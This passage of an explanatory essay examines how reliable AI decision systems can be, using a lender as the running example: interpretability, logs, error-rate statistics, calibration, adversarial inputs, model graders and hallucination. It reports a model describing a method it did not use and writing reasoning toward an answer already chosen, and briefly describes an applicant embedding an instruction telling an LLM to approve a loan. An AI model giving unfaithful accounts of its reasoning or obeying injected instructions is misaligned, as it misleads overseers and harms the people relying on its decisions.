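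Researchers traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

The order of the text can also mislead, because a model may settle on a later part before it writes an earlier one. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for that word were active before it began the second line. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a maths problem in which the model settled on the final number first and then produced steps that led to it. Apparently, a model can also write a chain of thought to reach an answer it has already settled on.

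Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. If loan applications were no easier, about three in four applicants would get no usable explanation. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. It might show that the missed payment contributed to a refusal, but not why the model attended to it.

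Researchers outside Anthropic can now apply the method with an open-source tool, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping.

The copies are improving slowly. One measure is the share of traced influence that runs through features rather than correction terms, which nobody can interpret. In a comparison on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised this share from 0.577 to 0.617. The method in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still takes the original model's attention patterns as given.

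### What a log can contain

Even without an explanation, an organisation can record everything that went into a decision and everything that came out.

| Record | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the model received the right facts |
| Retrieved passages | Whether a cited passage was there and supports the answer |
| Model version and settings | Which system made the decision, and how to run it again |
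| Tool calls and their results | Whether the program looked up the right person |
| Output, with any reasoning text | What the model wrote and what the applicant received |

Young's experiments kept a record of this kind for each of their 41,832 runs, with the time and the number of tokens as well.

If the lender's letter mentions three missed payments and the applicant has missed one, the log shows whether the wrong number came from the lender's database or from the model. The log can also rule out some causes. A model that never received the applicant's postcode can't have used it, although it might have inferred the area from something else in the letter. Unlike MYCIN's history tree, the log doesn't record the steps between the facts and the conclusion. The lender can partly make up for this by rerunning the logged prompt with one fact changed, as long as the provider still offers that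 version of the model.

The reasoning text may be missing from the log as well. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend that developers give access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. A lender using a model whose raw reasoning is withheld could keep only the summary.

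## How precisely can each system's error rate be known?

To measure a system's error rate, the lender needs test cases that resemble the applications it receives, along with the correct answer for each. It must also define the task and assign a cost to each type of mistake.

The same outputs can have very different error rates depending on the task. A correctly coded program makes no errors if the task is to apply the lender's 35% debt rule, but it might be wrong about one applicant in eight if the task is to refuse the people who would default and approve everyone else. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who calls a system dependable must state exactly what they are claiming.

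The correct outcomes needed to measure an error rate may come late or never. The lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. It could approve a few of them at random to find out, but some would default.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system makes 30 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, an observed rate of 3%. Another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin is

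$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

so the true rate is probably between about 2% and 4%. (A range calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.) Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

With no errors at all, this formula gives a margin of zero, as if the system were perfect. A better approach is to find how high the true rate could be before a clean test became surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials:

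$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases tested, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One error in the 30,000 cases would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300, and the tester would then need about 47,000 cases to bring it back below 1 in 10,000.

All of this assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are 30 small variations on each of ten applications, the lender may learn little more from them than from ten cases.

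### The reliability of aircraft software

A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights in total, so the failure rate must be no more than about one in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy of the software running, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear, on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

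A shorter test without failures supports a much weaker conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

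Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't get around this, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Aircraft do fly safely, so engineers must have some other source of confidence. They examine the design and build an argument that it contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident in that argument, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more such hours. Few aircraft are flying in the first year of service, so engineers might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The hours flown without failure that year then support a prediction for the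 second year.

But this depends on having good reasons to believe the design is sound. Engineers can give such reasons for a small set of rules. Bloomfield and Rushby think that systems with machine-learned parts may not qualify, in which case anyone testing a neural network or an LLM would not get the tenfold bonus.

Most automated decisions need far less reliability than aircraft do, and many are easier to test. A flight control program takes in ten or more inputs a second, so an acceptable failure rate per hour means a tiny failure rate per input. For a program that takes one input a day and a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. They add that the tester must also determine whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than running the program. Finding out whether a loan decision was right can take years.

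### Rules

Testing the lender's three rules against its policy takes eight cases, one for each row of the decision table. These cover every possibility, so if all eight come out as intended, the error rate for that task is zero, with no margin of error. If a neural network got eight cases right, the upper limit on its error rate would still be about 31%, because eight cases are a small sample of its possible inputs.

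Covering every row doesn't show whether the policy suits the people it applies to. To learn how often the 35% rule refuses someone who would have repaid, the lender needs a sample of real borrowers. The margins of error above apply to that estimate just as they would to an estimate of any model's error rate.

Showing that a rule is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that one is good. Suppose Robodebt's income averaging had given the wrong income for 30% of people. Checking 100 people's payslips would have put the error rate between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to justify stopping the scheme.

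Another advantage of rules-based systems is that testers can measure the error rate of a rule that rarely fires. If a rule applies to one applicant in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 applications will include it about once, so the overall error rate will be almost no guide to how often that rule errs. But the tester can read the rule's conditions and pick 300 past cases that meet them. Nobody has such a list of conditions for a neural network.

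### Counting two types of mistake

Suppose the lender tests its statistical model on 1,000 loans that it made before it had the model, 100 of which ended in default. The model would have refused everyone with an estimated risk above 30%. A confusion matrix sorts the results:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 60 | 90 |
| Model approves | 40 | 810 |

The model is wrong 130 times, an error rate of 13%. A program that approves everyone would be right about the 900 people who repaid and wrong about the 100 who didn't, an error rate of 10%. By error rate alone, the lender should choose that program, even though it doesn't screen anyone.

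Weighting errors by their cost changes the ranking. If a default costs 7,000 and turning away a good customer costs 3,000 in lost interest, the model's 40 missed defaults and 90 wrongly rejected customers cost 40 × 7,000 + 90 × 3,000 = 550,000. Approving everyone would cost 700,000, from 100 defaults.

The two error rates also have different margins of error. The model misses 40 of the 100 defaulters, or 40%, give or take about 10 points. It refuses 90 of the 900 good customers, or 10%, give or take 2 points. Even a large test can be imprecise about the rare outcome that people care about most. The pneumonia network's results in Indiana had the same problem.

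A neural network that scored the same applications would produce the same kind of table, and the lender would read it the same way.

### Calibration

With these costs, a cut-off of 30% makes sense. For an applicant with exactly a 30% risk, approving costs 0.3 × 7,000 = 2,100 on average, and so does refusing, at 0.7 × 3,000. But this only works if people to whom the model assigns a 30% risk really default about 30% of the time. To check, the lender can sort the same 1,000 loans into bands:

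| Estimated risk | Loans | Average estimate | Actually defaulted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 4% | 15 (2.5%) | 1.5 points |
| 10% to 30% | 250 | 16% | 25 (10%) | 6 points |
| 30% to 50% | 100 | 38% | 33 (33%) | 5 points |
| Above 50% | 50 | 64% | 27 (54%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of loans in each band:

$$0.6(1.5) + 0.25(6) + 0.1(5) + 0.05(10) = 3.4 \text{ points}$$

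The model overestimates the risk in every band, so some applicants just above the cut-off probably belong below it. The largest gap, 10 points in the top band, is also the least certain. That band has 50 loans, so its default rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The 6-point gap in the second band is more certain, because the margin of error there is under 4 points.

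A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every applicant a 10% risk would have no calibration error on these loans, but it wouldn't rate any applicant as riskier than another.

LLMs can also state how confident they are, and testers can check those statements in the same way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. The models of early 2025 did poorly on both. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes low accuracy and systematic overconfidence. Those models are long out of date, and a test of expert questions doesn't show how well calibrated a model would be on loan applications.

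### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can explain.

Suppose a network reads a scan and assigns probabilities to pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A hospital wants a set of possible diagnoses for each patient that includes the correct one 90% of the time. It takes 99 scans that the network did not train on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.75. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.75 or less, which means a probability of at least 25%.

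If the network gives probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives 45%, 40% and 15%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure, so a doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain.

If the new patient is like the other 99, the score for their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, although a poor network will produce large sets.

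This assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The assumption fails if the hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all patients. The sets might contain the right answer for 95% of a group that makes up four-fifths of patients and for 70% of everyone else. The 90% is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 scans. With any one choice, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%. A hospital that wants a tighter range needs more scans.

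### Distribution shift

A margin of error allows only for the chance that the lender picked 1,000 unusual cases, not for the chance that next year's applicants will be different. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Some shifts do damage even though the system works exactly as before. Suppose a network catches 90% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 34% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the Mount Sinai data, about 82% of its alarms are correct. Where the share is 1.2%, as in the NIH data, only about 10% are correct:

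$$\frac{0.012 \times 0.9}{0.012 \times 0.9 + 0.988 \times 0.1} \approx 0.10$$

A hospital can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients.

Other shifts change what the inputs mean. The network that had learned to recognise hospitals did much worse in Indiana because knowing the hospital was useless there. In lending, a missed payment might normally be a bad sign but a poor guide in a recession, when many reliable people miss one. No calculation on the old test cases can show how much such a shift changes the error rate. The lender has to collect new cases with known outcomes, and conditions may have changed again by the time it has them.

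Hand-written rules are exposed to shift too, as the Boston hospital's amiodarone alert showed when the drug's code changed.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. For images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and a simple linear model shows why. Suppose the model adds up 10,000 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.05, brightening those with positive weights and darkening the rest. Each change moves the score by only 0.0005, but they all push in the same direction:

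$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$$

If the score is the log odds of a disease, this could raise it from −2.5 to 2.5, and the estimated probability from 8% to 92%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.05. A tester could therefore run the model on a million randomly speckled images and never find the weakness. Deep networks often respond to small changes in a similar way, although they aren't linear.

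The tester can calculate the worst case exactly for the linear model. This is much harder for a deep network, so testers usually run attacks and report how many succeed. The result depends on how good the attacks were, and someone may later find a better one.

People can also deliberately cause errors in the other kinds of system. An applicant who knows the 35% rule can move a debt into a relative's name. If an LLM reads the application letter, the applicant can add a sentence telling it to approve the loan. In each case, the applicant has chosen the input because it causes an error, so an error rate measured on randomly drawn cases doesn't apply.

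### Grading open-ended answers

The lender can use a confusion matrix to test an LLM on a fixed question, such as whether to refuse an applicant. The LLM's letters are harder to score because many versions would be acceptable. A program that compares each letter word for word with a sample letter would mark nearly all of them wrong, so someone has to read and grade them.

Human graders are an inconsistent standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of research on exam marking. In 1912 and 1913, teachers who graded identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. In a British medical examination, the examiner's strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In a computing study, 28 graders with the same marking guide showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again.

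Many developers now use another LLM as the grader because it is cheap and fast. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle everyday situations between people and robots, compared its model grader with three human annotators. The grader agreed with the human majority on about 90% of items, about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The paper also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, at about 0.8. If two graders would agree half the time by guessing, 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

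Agreement of 90% sounds high, but it can ruin the measurement of a low error rate. Suppose 3% of the lender's letters contain a mistake and the grader misjudges 10% of letters of either kind. The share it marks as wrong is

$$0.03 \times 0.9 + 0.97 \times 0.1 = 0.124$$

The lender would measure 12.4%, four times the true rate, and most of the letters marked as wrong would be correct. If it knew that the grader was wrong exactly 10% of the time, it could calculate the true rate of 3%. If the grader's real error rate were 9% or 12%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of about 4% or 0.5%. To measure rare mistakes, the lender needs either a much better grader or people to check carefully the letters that the grader marks as wrong and a sample of those it passes.

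A model used as a grader might also favour answers from its own family. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual models' descriptions of alien creatures are, used a panel of three model graders. Four of the tested models were each from the same family as a grader. All four kept the same rank when the researchers removed the related grader, so favouritism doesn't explain their ranks.

### Wording, leaks and updates

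*AlienBench* also repeated its test with five rewordings of the prompt. The scores changed, and only part of the models' ranking stayed the same. An LLM's score therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test, and a lender that rewrites its prompt has to test again.

Ordinary margins of error leave out differences between graders and between wordings. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, cites Solomon Messing's finding that this makes standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of 1 point should then be about 1.7 to 2.5 points.

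Uncertainty affects rankings most, because neighbouring models often have similar scores. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then audited the ranking by redrawing the set of prompts at random 10,000 times and ranking the models again each time. The last model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, but the first, whose score was based on just three prompts, stayed first in only 68%.

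Leaked test questions make an LLM's error rate look too low. LLMs train on text from the web, and if that text includes a test and its answers, a model can reproduce the answers without being able to do the task. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them, or its developers tuned it to them. The lender's own past applications make a good private test as long as nobody has published them or used them to train the model.

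A measured error rate can also stop being accurate without warning. A company that rents an LLM over the internet requests it by name and can't verify which weights it is using. Sarkar points out that if a provider quietly revised a model under the same name, he could not tell the effect from ordinary variation between runs using his measurements. The provider also withdrew four of the eight models he tested within about ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can repeat the study as he designed it. A lender that keeps a neural network on its own computers can test the same weights for as long as it likes.

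### Humanity's First Exam

Even a precise and current accuracy figure may not show how a model's errors are distributed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The Google team ran 18 models on them and published the results in November 2026.

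| What the model has to do | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Answer one question correctly on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Solve a family at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Solve all four questions in a family on each of four tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 86% |

The last measure counts a family as correct only if all 16 answers are right. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on single tries and got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. The weakest model did so for 18.6% of families.

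Astra solved 92.4% of the families every time, which means that its errors were partly concentrated in particular families. With the same 97.8% accuracy, it would have solved about 70% (0.978¹⁶) of the families every time if its errors had fallen at random across all questions and tries, and close to 98% if it had failed completely on a few families and never anywhere else.

For the lender, whether errors follow a pattern matters as much as how many there are. If an LLM always misreads applications with two debts, staff can learn to check those, but if it misreads a random 2% of all applications, they would have to check every one. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors also add up when a model works through many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fail a 23-step task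 more often than it succeeds.

Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private to limit leaks. A model that fails one question is more likely to fail its variants, so the researchers calculated margins of error by resampling whole families of variants instead of single answers. With only 136 families, Astra's 92.4% result still has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points.

The exam's questions are not a representative sample of everyday use, and the researchers did not intend them to be. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers. Some questions are tricky for people too. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. A lender that processes only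 text can't take 86% as the reliability of its own system. It could use the same method to test that system, changing the order of the facts or the applicant's name in real applications and running each version several times to see whether the decision stays correct.

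## Why do language models hallucinate, and can the other systems?

Suppose the lender's LLM writes a refusal letter with three errors. The letter cites a court decision, Harlow v. Northgate Finance, that doesn't exist. It states that paragraph 4 of the lending policy requires two years in the same job, although paragraph 4 is only about debt. And it gives the applicant's debt as 45% of income, because the model divided 12,000 by 30,000 incorrectly.

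The model invented the court decision. The policy in its prompt doesn't support the sentence about paragraph 4, and wouldn't even if another paragraph did require two years in a job. The 45% is an ordinary arithmetic mistake. To catch all three errors, a reviewer needs a legal database, the policy and a calculator.

Researchers disagree about which of these errors are hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a model's answer that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, because the answer contradicts the prompt. An older mathematical framework, described in *Innovation* (2026), counts any statement absent from the training text as a hallucination. Under that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something true that is not in Wikipedia.

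*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different things.

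### Systems with a fixed set of outputs

The lender's logistic regression can't cite Harlow v. Northgate, because its only output is a number between 0 and 1. A network that sorts scans into three diagnoses can pick the wrong one but can't make up a fourth. A rules-based program can print whole sentences, but people wrote them in advance and left blanks for the figures. If a clerk has typed the wrong debt, the program will state it as a fact, but someone can find and correct the record it was copied from.

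This protection comes from the output format, so an LLM can have it too. If the lender's software lets the model return only "approve" or "refuse", the model can't invent a court decision either.

A system that chooses from a fixed set of outputs can still assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A network that has learned to recognise the hospital a scan came from might give a 99% probability of pneumonia for healthy lungs. A reviewer cannot check this result by looking it up, and needs a second reading of the scan or a later test result to find the error.

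An invented court decision looks like a real one, but a search can show that it doesn't exist. In 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers had searched for the decisions and couldn't find them.

Checking an LLM's answers is slow because it takes many searches. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check ten LLM answers on research topics. The answers contained more than 120 separate claims, and the work took about ten hours.

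### Why true training text isn't enough

LLMs repeat some falsehoods from their training text. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*) proves that a model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if all of that text is true. The proof is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before any further training on instructions and graded answers.

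The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can double as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above some cut-off. The classifier's test is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half false ones picked at random. The two error rates are then linked:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

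- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible enough to consider. The cut-off is $1/|E|$.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of training text that those statements make up.

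The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. Each false statement is $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model gave them too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the right total probability to the statements below the cut-off. The true statements there have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest of the total goes to false ones.

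For example, take 1,000 people who appear equally often in text about birthdays, and a model that has learned 800 of the dates. It gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, which comes to 1 in 365,000 per statement. There are 364,000 false statements, so the cut-off is 1 in 364,000, and the classifier rejects everything about those 200 people, including their real birthdays. It is therefore wrong about a fifth of the true half of the test, or 10% overall. Here δ is zero, so

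$$\text{err} \geq 2(0.10) - \frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000} \approx 0.197$$

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so in this case the bound is nearly exact.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list which birthdays a real model has failed to learn, so Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large sample are of people who appear only once, about 20% of the mentions in fresh text will be of people who didn't appear in the sample at all. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about 20%. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it often.

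The exact theorem subtracts corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guarantee is about 18%.

Invented references don't fit this pattern well. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications usually appear many times in training text, in CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists, yet models have often made up references. They suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does. The same is probably true of well-known court decisions, which later decisions cite often.

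The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a model is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, but further training can move a model toward giving that answer more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

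*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. In that proof, hallucination means any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so "I don't know" would seem to count too.

### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks don't reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

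Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right should answer if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces the left side to p − t, so answering gains points on average only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while one that is 80% likely would gain 0.2. The lender's 30% cut-off for loans came from weighing two costs in much the same way.

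They tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 with a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. With no rule in the prompt, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

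A transformer can abstain by computing the next token, as it does for any other answer, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues instead that a transformer can't choose to withhold an answer, because all it does is compute the next token. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, and less often when its confidence was higher, although nobody had given it a threshold.

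A better objection is that the theory doesn't show how much hallucination comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate their effects experimentally.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The four leading models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But with no safeguard and a penalty of either 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

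How often smaller models abstain seems to depend on the wording of the prompt and very little on the confidence threshold it sets. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%, but with that line in place, changing the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the models the probability that their answer was correct and they only had to compare two numbers.

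*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that telling models they would lose points for wrong answers left their error rate on medical questions largely unchanged. Some models did respond to the penalties on harder, graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o declined to answer about 21% of the time when a wrong answer lost 100 points.

None of this refutes Kalai and colleagues, whose main argument is about how developers train and select models. A sentence in a prompt may well not be enough to make a model trained under one marking scheme adapt to another. So the lender shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

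The lender could instead ask the model for its confidence and have an ordinary program withhold the doubtful answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that applying the optimal rule to models' stated confidence could improve their scores. But the program needs to be adjusted for the questions it will be used on. When Moon adjusted one on a set of trivia questions and used it on a different set with a 75% threshold, the program did worse than the line offering "I abstain".

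### Hallucination without a random draw

A common explanation of hallucination is that an LLM draws its words at random and sometimes draws an unlikely one. This does happen, and always choosing the most likely word would prevent these unlikely draws.

But the most likely word can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives 3 July a 2% probability of being someone's birthday and every other date less. If it always picks the most likely date, it will answer "3 July" every time, and that answer will probably be wrong.

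Moon's models always chose the most likely token, so their answers involved no random sampling. When the prompt told them never to abstain, they still got 39% to 65% of the questions wrong, depending on the version. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates changed little across temperature settings.

Kim and colleagues separate errors that a change of wording or settings can fix from errors that it can't. They asked two models the same questions in 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and five settings for choosing tokens, including one that always chose the most likely one. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Existing remedies worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

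Randomness can help to expose a hallucination. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested relies on a model giving different answers when it is guessing, so it would catch few confabulations in a model that gave the same wrong answer every time.

### How often do current models make things up?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, publishes a hallucination rate for each model. Its definition is unusual:

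$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 30%. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of all its responses are wrong.

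The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The table's other figures for these two models can be calculated from these scores, with some rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" |
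|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious example | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Knowledgeable example | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

The knowledgeable example makes fewer errors than the cautious one, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high because it almost never abstains. Among the real models, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about four or five times as many wrong ones. A lender that can't check each letter would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, while a researcher who checks everything might prefer Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

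Models have improved quickly on this test. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that the best net score was only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

### Does looking things up help?

HalluHard tests whether models hallucinate less in longer conversations when they can search for facts they lack. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a second LLM asks two follow-up questions. The prompts require citations. An automated judge looks up each cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For programming,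 the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead.

These are the hallucination rates for two of the strongest models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
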